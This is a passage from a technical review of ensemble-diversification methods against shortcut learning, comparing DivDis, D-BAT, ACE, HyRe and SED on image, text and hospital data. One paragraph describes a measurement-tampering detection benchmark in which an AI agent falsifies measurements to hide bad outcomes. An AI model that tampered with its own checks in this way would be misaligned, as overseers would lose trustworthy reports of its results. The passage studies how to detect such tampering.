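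*Inspection* uses no new labels, but the person inspecting must already know which feature is the intended one. Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the image regions that influence a head's answer. On a domino from the training set, both heads predicted the same class, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle, so someone who knows that the vehicle matters can choose a head from that one image. This works well when the two features occupy different parts of the image. It would help much less with tissue stains, which colour the whole image.

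All three methods lead to the same final accuracy provided that they pick the same head. They differ only in what the choice costs.

### Points on a plane

The simplest experiment uses points in a square centred on the origin. The labelled points lie only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so a vertical line, a horizontal line and any diagonal between them separate the two classes equally well. The unlabelled points cover the whole square, and the true boundary is the vertical line.

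With two heads, the training loss fell first, and both heads learned much the same rule that an ordinary network learns. After about 100 steps, the mutual information also began to fall, and the heads diverged until one used the horizontal coordinate and the other used the vertical one. This still happened when Lee and colleagues added noise that made the correct coordinate harder to use.

Diversify and Disambiguate then trained 20 linear heads at once. They spread over the whole range of lines that fit the labels, including the diagonal that ordinary training finds. Twenty heads cannot all be independent of one another on this task, so training can only make the penalty small on average across pairs. The heads spread out because this lowers the penalty. Twenty evenly spread heads have an average mutual information of about 0.38 bits per pair, compared with 0.47 bits for two groups of ten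 identical heads.

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with independently trained models on a three-dimensional version of the task, where any one of the three coordinates is enough to fit the labels. They measured how strongly each model's predictions correlated with each coordinate, for groups of two, three and five models. The independently trained models all relied on the three coordinates about equally, whereas different DivDis heads relied more on different coordinates.

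Ensemble members can agree too much even when no feature is simpler than the others, as they did here. By contrast, Shah and colleagues had found that different random seeds made members differ when many 5-slab coordinates were equally simple. The members here probably agreed because linear features are easy to combine and a diagonal boundary leaves the widest margin between the labelled classes, so every seed led to the same compromise between the features.

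### When the shortcut is perfect in training

On Waterbirds-CC, where every labelled bird is on its usual background, Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with other pairs of classifiers:

| Two members or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| Plain ensemble, then choosing the better member | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

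In the third row, selecting between the two plainly trained networks added only 1.2 percentage points, about as much as the variation between runs. If either network had learned to use the bird, the selection stage would have found it and the gain would have been larger. The gain in the last row must therefore come mostly from the way DivDis trains its heads. The gradient penalty had only two classifiers here, far fewer than the dozens it works best with.

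The plain methods' exact scores are less reliable than the size of the gap. In another comparison in the same paper, a single plain network scored 7.0% on the worst group. Averaging two such networks would be unlikely to raise that to 34.8%, so the training settings probably differed. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) reports 30.3% for a plain network at complete correlation.

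The same study also retrained the last layer of such a network on data in which 5% of the birds were on the unusual background. Worst-group accuracy rose to 83.3%, about the same as for DivDis. The plain network's features must have contained enough information about the bird, even though its original last layer had made little use of it. On this dataset, then, DivDis only has to get one head to use information that ordinary training already captures, and it needs very few labels to do so. In tests by Lee and colleagues, DivDis with 4 labels beat last-layer retraining with 128.

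They also ran the complete-correlation test on other data. Each CelebA task below is written with the label first and the shortcut second. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its shortcut is the presence of words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group has the highest training loss.

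| Worst-group accuracy | Plain training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC: mouth open, lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC: attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC: heavy makeup, big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

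Group DRO can do little here because the groups it should emphasise are missing from the training set. DivDis beat it by a wide margin on most tasks. The exception was wavy hair, where DivDis did worse than plain training. A plain network already classified 71.9% of the worst group correctly, so it cannot have relied mainly on cheekbones. When training already favours the core feature, a second head adds little, and forcing the two heads to disagree can make both worse.

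On the digit-and-vehicle dominoes, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy, while plain training, Group DRO and another reweighting method stayed at chance, 50%. These three methods caught up as Lee and colleagues added training examples in which the digit and the vehicle did not match. On a similar test, D-BAT's better member scored 73.3%.

DivDis can also separate more than two features, though not reliably. On the collages of four pictures, the best of four heads for each feature scored 99.4% on digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on vehicles. Eight networks with the gradient penalty did better on house numbers and vehicles but worse on digits and clothing. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, their version of the gradient method found only the digit, while DivDis's results changed little. However, DivDis used unlabelled collages in which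 the four pictures were unrelated, and the gradient method does not need these. With only two heads, DivDis did worse on all the harder pictures, so the user needs some idea of how many features there are.

### Hospital data

On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% at the test hospital. The best competing method that also used unlabelled patches reached 86.7%, and four others scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. This comparison is more informative than D-BAT's because the other methods also had unlabelled patches from outside the training hospitals, so using such patches cannot by itself explain the whole lead. However, DivDis also had a few labels for choosing its head. A run without the mutual-information penalty would show how much of the lead is due to the heads' independence.

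Chest X-rays contain a naturally occurring shortcut. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show a thin drain used to treat the condition, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain. Lee and colleagues measured how often a network ranks a random positive X-ray above a random negative one. For positive cases without a drain, this was 0.717 with plain training and 0.737 with DivDis. For cases with a drain, it fell from 0.904 to 0.902. DivDis therefore helped with the patients who still need a diagnosis, those without a drain, but the gain was small. It also required some knowledge of the shortcut, since the researchers had selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half of them showed a drain.

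### When training contains minority examples

DivDis loses its clear lead on the ordinary versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, which contain some minority examples. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure both give extra weight to the examples a biased network gets wrong. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy when researchers tuned its settings by average accuracy or by worst-group accuracy. Only the second requires group labels.

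| | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

With group labels for tuning, Just Train Twice is slightly better than DivDis on Waterbirds and far better on CelebA. Without them, DivDis is better on both, but its lead on CelebA is of little practical use because its 55.0% is barely better than guessing between two classes.

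CelebA has 1,387 labelled blond men, which is enough for a method that gives them extra weight. DivDis treats them like any other examples. Its penalty may be harmful here, because blond men are also rare among the unlabelled faces, so hair colour and gender are far from independent. DivDis therefore suits cases where labelled minority examples are missing or the groups are unknown, provided someone can collect unlabelled examples where the shortcut fails and label a handful of them. If the training set already has a useful number of minority examples and their groups are known, reweighting is the better choice.

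### Tuning without target labels

Lee and colleagues also argue that labelled data similar to the training data are enough to tune DivDis. On the standard version of Waterbirds, the settings of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that gave high accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data also gave high worst-group accuracy. They found a similar pattern on CelebA.

Daniels and colleagues doubt that this extends to complete correlation, where a head that uses only the shortcut has perfect accuracy on training-like data. In their experiments on this case, the loss on training-like data was unrelated to DivDis's performance on the target data. The two findings are compatible because 5% of the held-out pictures in ordinary Waterbirds contradict the shortcut, so their labels contain some of the needed information.

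Daniels and colleagues also reran DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds without target labels for tuning. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. That is higher than the 51.1% for plain training but well below the 81.0% and 85.6% that Lee and colleagues reported. A poor choice between the heads cannot explain the shortfall, because Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to match heads to features. Tuning is a more likely cause, although the two studies may also have differed in other ways.

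D-BAT did much worse in the rerun, scoring 33.1% with a standard deviation of 23.4 points. But the rerun used a penalty weight of 0.15, far above the 0.0001 to 0.01 that Daniels and colleagues themselves cite from the original experiments. The result mainly shows how much D-BAT depends on this setting.

### Disagreeing only where it is plausible

The rerun was part of a test of ACE, which Daniels and colleagues propose as a replacement. The user specifies the minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the two features conflict. In each batch, ACE selects the examples on which the heads are already most likely to disagree, up to that share, and trains the heads to disagree on them more confidently. It ignores the other unlabelled examples. For example, with a batch of 64, a share of 0.5 and balanced groups, ACE selects 16 examples for each of the two ways the heads can disagree.

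ACE rewards confident answers, so a head cannot lower the loss by answering 0.5 on the conflicts. On ordinary Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, only 3.2 points above that of DivDis and well within the variation between runs. Its other head identified the background correctly in 90.7% of pictures, compared with 72.9% for DivDis, so ACE separated the two features more cleanly. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can still learn to disagree on the basis of unrelated features, which is also a risk with D-BAT.

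They also tested both methods on language models, in a task called measurement tampering detection. Several measurements are meant to show whether an AI agent achieved a good outcome. In the trusted training data the measurements are always accurate, so they look good exactly when the outcome is good. In the untrusted data, the agent sometimes tampers with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. A classifier that has learned only whether the measurements look good will miss the tampering.

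The selection stage is unnecessary here because the agent is known never to tamper when the outcome is good. Whenever the two heads disagree, the one that predicts a bad outcome must therefore be the one that tracks the real outcome. On both datasets, ACE distinguished real from fake successes better than DivDis did, and DivDis did better than two simple baselines. The best method overall trains a classifier to recognise cases where individual measurements contradict one another. It had a clear lead on one dataset but almost none over ACE on the other. ACE and DivDis do not use such contradictions, so they might still work against an agent that tampers with every measurement consistently.

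### Other uses of disagreeing heads

In later work, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) generate the unlabelled data with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They find that at certain stages of its training, the model produces new combinations of features even if those features always occurred together in its training images. Ensemble members can then disagree on the generated images, so nobody has to collect real ones.

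Other work uses disagreement to find unfamiliar inputs. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several heads with a mutual-information penalty and treats unlabelled examples on which they disagree as outliers that belong to none of the known classes. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* compares five heads on a fixed network with and without a reward for disagreeing on blurred pictures. The reward improved the detection of unfamiliar satellite images by 0.8 points on one type of network and 2.0 on another. These gains are small and do not show whether any head stopped using a shortcut.

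*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes a more distantly related method. It adapts several versions of a model to unlabelled test data and pushes their gradients apart so that they do not all learn the same mistake. The paper reports consistent improvements on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

### Weighting many heads instead of choosing one

The first author of DivDis later changed the selection stage. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) train 100 heads on one network and give each a weight based on its errors on a few labelled examples:

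$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

where $L_k$ is the number of examples that head $k$ got wrong. After five labels, a head with one mistake has about 20 times the weight of a head with four. The method, HyRe, was designed mainly for reward models, whose users may want different things from the same language model.

Averaging many heads worked better than picking one. When the researchers sharpened the weights until one head had nearly all the weight, accuracy on tests of reward models was 92.9% with 20 labels, compared with 93.7% for the standard weights. Active querying mattered less than in DivDis. With 40 labels, choosing the examples on which the heads disagreed most gave 89.0%, compared with 88.8% for choosing at random. One well-chosen label can decide between two heads that contradict each other, but no single example can do this for 100 overlapping heads.

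HyRe has no penalty for agreement. Its heads differ because each includes a fixed random network, as in the method of Osband and colleagues. That seems to be enough to handle differences in taste but not changes in the data. On Camelyon17, weighting the heads raised the ensemble's score from 71.5% to 75.2%. This gain was smaller than the variation between runs, and the result was still far below DivDis's 90.4%. Weighting did not help on four other WILDS datasets. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that no weighting of the heads may have been able to represent the right predictor.

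## How the unlabelled data and the network decide what is found

D-BAT rewards a second network for contradicting the first on unlabelled data, while DivDis rewards heads for giving independent answers there. What each method finds therefore depends on which pictures the unlabelled data contain. Benoit and colleagues describe the mix by its spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the shortcut's answer matches the true label:

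$$r = P\bigl(h_{\text{shortcut}}(x) = h_{\text{true}}(x)\bigr).$$

For the bird pictures, $r$ is 1 when every bird is on its usual background, 0.5 when half are, and 0 when none are. In the ordinary Waterbirds training set, $r$ is 0.95.

### The two methods need different mixes

Benoit and colleagues prove their main result on a task much like the one Lee and colleagues used for DivDis, in which the data are points in a square. The true boundary is the vertical line through the centre, and the shortcut is the horizontal one. The labelled points lie only in the two quarters where both boundaries give the same label. To compare only the losses, they train DivDis's two classifiers one after the other, as in D-BAT. The first classifier has learned the shortcut, and the second can be any straight line through the centre.

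| Unlabelled points | $r$ | D-BAT's second rule | Sequential DivDis's second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the two rules conflict | 0 | The true rule | A diagonal |
| Spread evenly over the square | 0.5 | The shortcut with its answers reversed | The true rule |

D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the second rule contradicts the first on every unlabelled point. If the first rule is the shortcut and the ratio is 0, both the true rule and the reversed shortcut do this, but only the true rule fits the labels. At 0.5, the true rule agrees with the shortcut on half the unlabelled points, and only the reversed shortcut contradicts it on all of them.

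For DivDis, two rules that each split the points evenly are independent when they agree on exactly half of them. The labels already make the second rule agree with the shortcut on the share $r$ where shortcut and truth match. It must therefore contradict the shortcut on a fraction $c$ of the remaining points, with $(1-r)\,c = \tfrac12$, or

$$c = \frac{1}{2(1-r)}.$$

The shortcut is wrong on all of these remaining points, so $c$ is also the second rule's accuracy on them. This accuracy is 50% at a ratio of 0, 67% at 0.25 and 100% at 0.5. In the square, the boundary is at 45, 56 and 90 degrees for these three ratios, and 90 is the correct angle.

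When the ratio $r$ is above 0.5, no rule that fits the labels can be independent of the shortcut, but the true rule still has the lowest penalty of these rules. Its penalty is $H(r)$ bits lower than that of a copy of the shortcut, where $H$ is the binary entropy. The difference is 0.81 bits at a ratio of 0.75, 0.29 at 0.95 and 0 at 1.

The proof for D-BAT assumes that every predicted probability is exactly 0 or 1. Agreement on a single point then makes the penalty infinite, so Benoit and colleagues conclude that D-BAT reverses the shortcut at a ratio of 0.5 whatever the penalty weight $\alpha$. But under cross-entropy, a wrong prediction made with certainty on a labelled point also makes the loss infinite, so this conclusion follows only for a training loss that stays finite.

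With less extreme probabilities, $\alpha$ matters. The calculation used earlier for D-BAT's penalty weight gives the correct label on a matching input a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha r}.$$

This stays above one half as long as $\alpha r < 1$. The second network therefore keeps the right answers at every ratio $r$ below 1 when $\alpha = 1$, but begins to reverse them at a ratio of 0.2 when $\alpha = 5$.

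In simulations with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, linear classifiers were close to the predicted lines, though D-BAT's boundary turned gradually as the ratio rose. When Benoit and colleagues used small neural networks instead, D-BAT misclassified labelled points at ratios of 0.25 and 0.5. The original form of DivDis, which trains both heads at once, found both rules at a ratio of 0.5 but missed the true one at 0.

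### Dominoes and faces

Benoit and colleagues tested this on images using the dominoes that join a digit to a car or truck. They set the ratio by varying how many digits in the unlabelled images were paired with the same vehicle as in training. D-BAT was again best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. At other ratios, a method's accuracy on evenly mixed test images dropped by up to 30 percentage points. Both methods fell to chance as the ratio approached 1, because the shortcut then matches the true label on the unlabelled data too. Dominoes with clothing showed a similar trend.

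The effect was much smaller on CelebA faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as a perfect shortcut in training:

| Average test accuracy | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| Sequential DivDis | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

The order is as predicted, but moving from one method's best ratio to the other's lowers accuracy by less than 2 points, while having no conflicting faces lowers it by 8 to 13. Sequential DivDis also does as well as D-BAT at D-BAT's best ratio. So on faces, having some conflicts in the unlabelled data matters much more than matching their share to the method. These are average accuracies, however, and worst-group accuracy might have varied more.

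### Why D-BAT also worked on mixed data

This result seems hard to reconcile with the original D-BAT experiments. Pagliardini and colleagues reported large gains when the disagreement data came from the test distribution, where the shortcut is random. If D-BAT needs a reversed shortcut, these gains should have been small.

The Coloured MNIST result is consistent with this. With ten classes and ten random colours, the colour matches the digit only about 10% of the time, giving a ratio of about 0.1, which is close to the ratio where D-BAT does best. Random colours would give a ratio of 0.5 only if there were two classes. Waterbirds does have a ratio of 0.5, and D-BAT gained only 2.7 points there.

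The two dominoes datasets are harder to explain. Their ratio is about 0.5, yet D-BAT's better member scored 73.3% with vehicles and 94.8% with clothing. Part of the explanation is that these scores, though high, may not be the best D-BAT can reach. Pagliardini and colleagues never trained on dominoes with a reversed digit, which might have raised the vehicles score well above 73.3%. The clothing score, however, could have risen by at most 5.2 points.

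The small penalty weights in the original experiments may also have helped. Benoit and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 in their main experiments so that the disagreement term would take full effect. At a ratio of 0.5, the formula above gives the correct label on matching inputs a probability of only 0.29 when $\alpha$ is 5, compared with 0.67 when $\alpha$ is 1, the largest value in the original experiments.

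Too strong a penalty cannot be the whole explanation. When Benoit and colleagues chose the best $\alpha$ for each ratio on the dominoes with vehicles, D-BAT still did best at a ratio of 0. Larger values of $\alpha$ also generally gave better accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if the penalty's strength were the main problem.

A weaker incentive to learn the harder core feature could explain this finding. If the labels fix the second network's answers on matching inputs, it can lower its penalty only on conflicting ones. Using the core feature there reduces the penalty from about 3.24 to 0.04 nats per picture, which lowers the average weighted penalty by $3.2\,\alpha\,(1-r)$. Evenly mixed data therefore halve the incentive, and a larger $\alpha$ makes up for some of the loss. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. Benoit and colleagues report no tuning of $\alpha$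 for the dominoes with clothing, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two studies on that dataset comes from $\alpha$.

Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the spurious ratio $r$ and mixing the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio. The ratio is the shortcut's accuracy, so if a plainly trained network relies entirely on the shortcut, its accuracy on a few labelled inputs from the new conditions is an estimate of $r$. With 50 correct answers out of 100, the ratio is probably between 0.4 and 0.6. If the network also uses the core feature, its accuracy will overstate the ratio.

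### Many different rules can all be wrong

Even with a suitable mix, requiring disagreement leaves many rules to choose from. With two classes, a network flexible enough to label new inputs in any way can label $N$ pictures in $2^N$ ways. Benoit and colleagues prove that $2N-1$ of these labellings exist such that any two agree on at most half the pictures and none is right on more than half.

An ensemble can be very diverse and still have no member worth choosing. Suppose the true labels of four new pictures are waterbird, waterbird, landbird, landbird, or WWLL. The seven members of an ensemble could label them WWWW, LLLL, WLWL, LWLW, WLLW, LWWL and LLWW. Any two of these labellings differ on at least two pictures, but the first six are each right on exactly two pictures, and LLWW is right on none.

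Benoit and colleagues argue that D-BAT and DivDis can find useful rules with only two members because the network is biased towards some rules over others. They measured this bias by training two networks from different seeds on the labels a rule gives and counting how often the networks agreed on unseen images. On CIFAR-10 images divided into two groups of five classes, agreement was 0.83 for the true rule and 0.63 for a rule with random answers outside the training set. The rules found by D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, close to the true rule and well above the random one.

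But these rules were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The methods had found rules that networks learn consistently, but not the intended one. Deep ensembles have the same weakness, because networks trained from different seeds can agree on a rule that is easy to learn even when it is wrong.

### Architecture and pretraining

If the rule a method finds depends on which rules the network learns most easily, changing the network should change the result. Benoit and colleagues tested ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC for six of them, averaged over three seeds. ViT is the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. MoCo pretraining trains a network to match altered copies of the same image, and masked pretraining trains it to fill in hidden patches.

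| Network and pretraining | Plain network | D-BAT, second network | DivDis, better head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT, none | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ViT, masked | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

The best network for both methods was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels, the kind that the original Waterbirds experiments used. Replacing it with the next best network lowered the score by 10 points for D-BAT and 21 for DivDis. Without pretraining, neither method scored above 25%.

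A network's accuracy after plain training was a poor guide to how much the methods would help. The ResNet-50 and the ViT pretrained on ImageNet labels scored similarly after plain training, but DivDis raised one by 40 points and lowered the other by 10. The ViT with masked pretraining scored poorly after plain training and gained 44 points from D-BAT. It also had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning among the networks compared, so ImageNet accuracy was not a reliable guide either.

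The 70.5% that Benoit and colleagues got with DivDis is 12 points below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues had switched off DivDis's usual random alterations of the training images and used a different copy of the dataset, so even these settings may matter a good deal.

They also tested Office-Home, the collection of everyday objects in different styles, where the best network was the ViT pretrained on ImageNet labels. The next best scored 17 points lower with D-BAT and 15 points lower with DivDis. But the gap was also 15 points after plain training, so most of it reflects how good the networks are in general. DivDis reduced the best network's accuracy from 75.9% to 70.7%.

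### When the data suit one network and not another

Unlabelled data has a separate spurious ratio for each possible shortcut. The relevant ratio for D-BAT is the one for the shortcut that its first network has learned. Different architectures may learn different shortcuts from the same training set.

Benoit and colleagues built an extreme case from CIFAR-10, where the true task was to separate two groups of five classes. They chose two artificial rules for dividing the images, one especially easy for a simple fully connected network to learn and the other especially easy for a ResNet-18. They trained on the roughly 12,000 images where both rules match the true label, so each network had its own perfect shortcut. In the unlabelled images, one shortcut was reversed (a ratio of 0) and the other was uninformative (0.5).

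| Reversed shortcut | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet-18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Both rows used the same training images. Changing only the unlabelled images made D-BAT succeed with one architecture and fall almost to chance with the other. As Benoit and colleagues moved gradually from one set of unlabelled images to the other, the accuracies also changed gradually. The pattern was the same but less extreme when a ViT replaced the fully connected network, and the ViT still scored 68.1% with the unlabelled images that suited it less.

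Benoit and colleagues chose the shortcuts to produce this effect, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is. They also tested only D-BAT. Still, an architecture that works well with one collection of unlabelled data may need to be tested again when the collection changes.

### More than two members

Training more members to find the right rule brought little or no improvement when Benoit and colleagues tried it with the second-best network for each method. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's second member had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1%. The third, fourth and fifth scored about 45%, so adding them did not improve on the best member. DivDis's best head scored 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five, and these differences are well within the variation between runs. On Office-Home, a third D-BAT member added 0.7 points, while extra heads made DivDis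 slightly worse. With as many as 64 heads, DivDis's accuracy on Waterbirds-CC dropped.

This is expected for D-BAT, because with two classes, if two members already disagree, a third must agree with one of them. For DivDis, Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging the penalty over so many pairs of heads makes it hard to minimise.

The finding is strongest for datasets with one main shortcut. Lee and colleagues had found that two heads were too few for collages of four pictures in which each picture predicted the label. More members can help when there are more features to find, but they do not make up for a network that does not easily learn the right feature.

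### Generating the missing combinations

Unlabelled data with the right mix may be expensive or impossible to collect. Scimeca and colleagues instead generate the data with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The model then produces new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

How often the generated images combine features in new ways depends on how long the model has trained. Scimeca and colleagues measured this on ColorDSprites, a set of simple shapes that vary in colour, orientation, size and shape. In the training images, all four features indicate the same one of three classes. A separate classifier, trained on every combination, identified the new combinations among the generated images. They found three stages:

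- Early in training, many images contain new combinations but do not yet look like the data.
- In an intermediate stage, fewer images contain new combinations, but the images look realistic.
- Late in training, the model reproduces its training data almost perfectly, and new combinations become rare.

Images generated midway through training are the most useful. Early images are easy to tell apart from real ones, so ensemble members could disagree on them for irrelevant reasons. Late images have a spurious ratio close to 1, which leaves members nothing to disagree about. Scimeca and colleagues used images generated after 100 passes through the data for ColorDSprites and after 800 for UTKFace, a set of faces labelled by age, ethnicity and gender.

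Someone with only correlated images could not train the classifier that identified these stages. Scimeca and colleagues therefore suggest training ensembles on images from several points in the diffusion model's training, then choosing a point where diversity is high and accuracy has dropped little.

They trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks with five different penalties, using either 3,000 generated images or real images with uncorrelated features. They then tested which feature each member relied on most. Without a penalty, all 100 relied on colour in ColorDSprites and on ethnicity in UTKFace. The table gives the share of members that relied on another feature:

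| Penalty | ColorDSprites, real | ColorDSprites, generated | UTKFace, real | UTKFace, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, as in DivDis | 14% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Cross-entropy between members | 1% | 4% | 29% | 6% |
| Divergence between members | 9% | 11% | 24% | 6% |
| Absolute distance from the average | 9% | 11% | 38% | 23% |
| Squared distance from the average | 16% | 7% | 37% | 17% |

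Generated images can thus make some members stop using the shortcut without any new data. They worked about as well as real images on the simple shapes but clearly less well on faces. Even so, the diversity of the members' predictions was almost always within 5% of the level reached with real images. Evidently, the members can disagree by a similar amount even when fewer of them use another feature.

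Most members that stopped using colour used size instead, the next easiest feature. With generated images, at most 2 of the 100 members relied on shape, so if shape were the core feature, someone would have to identify those two. On CelebA, where the shortcut was pale skin and the other feature was an oval face, at most 9 members switched with generated images and at most 14 with real ones. No members switched with the mutual-information penalty.

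Ensemble members that rely most on another feature also don't necessarily use it well. Averaged over the ensemble, accuracy on the features other than the shortcut rose by only 3 to 8 points on ColorDSprites and 3 to 5 on UTKFace. Accuracy on images like the training data fell. With the absolute-distance penalty and generated images, it dropped from 100% to 78.4% on ColorDSprites and from 92.0% to 81.6% on UTKFace.

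An earlier workshop paper, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), reports that 46% of members gave up ethnicity when the divergence penalty was used with generated faces. But average accuracy on training-like faces fell from 93.1% to 58.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Many of these members had probably lost the shortcut without learning much in its place, because a member that had learned to use gender well would still be accurate on those faces, where gender also predicts the labels.

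### Selecting hard training examples

Rubinstein and colleagues do without additional images altogether. Their method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), uses D-BAT's penalty on the labelled training examples but concentrates it on those the ensemble finds hard. If $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on example $n$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in the current batch, the example's penalty has the weight

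$$w_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}.$$

Early in training, when the average loss might be 2, an example with a loss of 4 has a weight of 1. Once the average has fallen to 0.5, the same loss gives a weight of 16. The ensemble therefore has time to learn the task before its members disagree strongly. Each step compares only one random pair of members, which saves computation.

This comes close to what Abe and colleagues had called for, a reward that acts only on mistakes, because the mistakes are known on labelled data.

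On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet categories in other styles, a SED ensemble of five scored 48.7%. A single network scored 44.7%, and an ensemble whose members had different training settings scored 46.5%. With 50 members, SED reached 53.8% and the ensemble with different settings reached 48.5%. These gains were larger than D-BAT's in the same study.

However, the gains came from averaging. When Rubinstein and colleagues picked the best single member for each test set, SED was only about as good as the best ordinary ensembles. A member that had switched to a much more reliable feature should have stood out in this comparison. More varied errors are enough to explain the improvement.

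SED can also produce too much disagreement. In the version that was best at detecting slightly corrupted photographs, the five members gave five different answers to nearly every picture, including ordinary ones, and the ensemble's accuracy on ImageNet was 1.0%. A version suited to detecting unfamiliar categories was 82.9% accurate, compared with about 85% for the other ensembles.

Whether SED could break a shortcut depends on the training set. In ordinary Waterbirds, the hard examples would include many waterbirds on land, so the penalty would fall mostly on pictures where the shortcut fails. But these pictures are labelled, and the ordinary loss trains every member to fit them, so pushing the members to disagree there means pushing some of them to be wrong. If the shortcut is completely correlated with the label, the training set has no such pictures, so any selection from it has a spurious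 ratio of 1, and the hard examples are only unusual or mislabelled ones.

### Blurring the training images

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (August 2026) blurs each training image with 30% probability and rewards its five heads for disagreeing on the blurred ones. The reward is the average divergence between each head's prediction and the heads' average prediction, so it equals the mutual information later used to measure the ensemble's uncertainty.

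In the preliminary test on an ordinary ensemble, blurring satellite pictures raised mutual information from 0.023 to as much as 0.288. The trained heads also helped detect unfamiliar pictures. With one type of network, three copies with five heads each scored 97.1 out of 100 at detecting pictures from another satellite collection, while five complete networks scored 94.8. The three copies had 38% fewer parameters than the five networks.

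None of this requires a head to use a different feature. Blurring does not change a bird's background, so under complete correlation the blurred images have a spurious ratio of 1. At that ratio, both D-BAT and DivDis fell to chance performance on the dominoes. The heads may all still classify a sharp photograph of a mallard in front of trees as "landbird".

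## Using disagreement to decide when to ask for help

A diverse ensemble could help with the mallard in two ways. One member might use the bird, which gives the right answer to anyone who knows to trust that member. The members might also disagree, which would prompt a person to check the picture. The experiments with D-BAT and DivDis mostly report the accuracy of the better member, which measures only the first benefit. Two members that both use the bird would score well, but comparing their predictions would not reveal the mistakes they share.

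Measuring how well disagreement warns of errors requires two other numbers. One is the share of minority errors that disagreement flags at a fixed deferral rate, for example when a person has time to check 5% of all inputs. The other is the false alarm rate, the share of majority inputs that the system also sends to that person. D-BAT's uncertainty tests don't include either number for minority examples.

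### An example with 1,000 pictures

In a made-up example, 50 of 1,000 bird pictures show a bird on the wrong background, so the spurious ratio is 0.95. If all members of a plain ensemble classify by background, they get those 50 wrong and never disagree.

In a different pair, one member follows the background and the other uses the bird. The second member misclassifies a random 10% of pictures, whatever the background. The two disagree on the 45 minority pictures that the second member gets right and on the 95 of the 950 majority pictures that it gets wrong. Deferring on every disagreement therefore sends 140 pictures to a person.

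A third system uses two models trained to disagree on any input that does not look like the training set. If all 1,000 pictures come from a new camera, the system may defer on every one.

| System | Pictures deferred | Minority errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 |
| Background member and bird member | 140 | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 |
| Pair that disagrees on everything unfamiliar | 1,000 | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 |

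When the pair with a bird member defers the 140 pictures its members disagree on, it catches 45 of the 50 errors and gets only 5 of the remaining 860 pictures wrong. Deferring 140 pictures at random would catch about 7 errors. But if a person can check only 50 pictures, and nothing distinguishes one disagreement from another, the pair catches about 16 errors.

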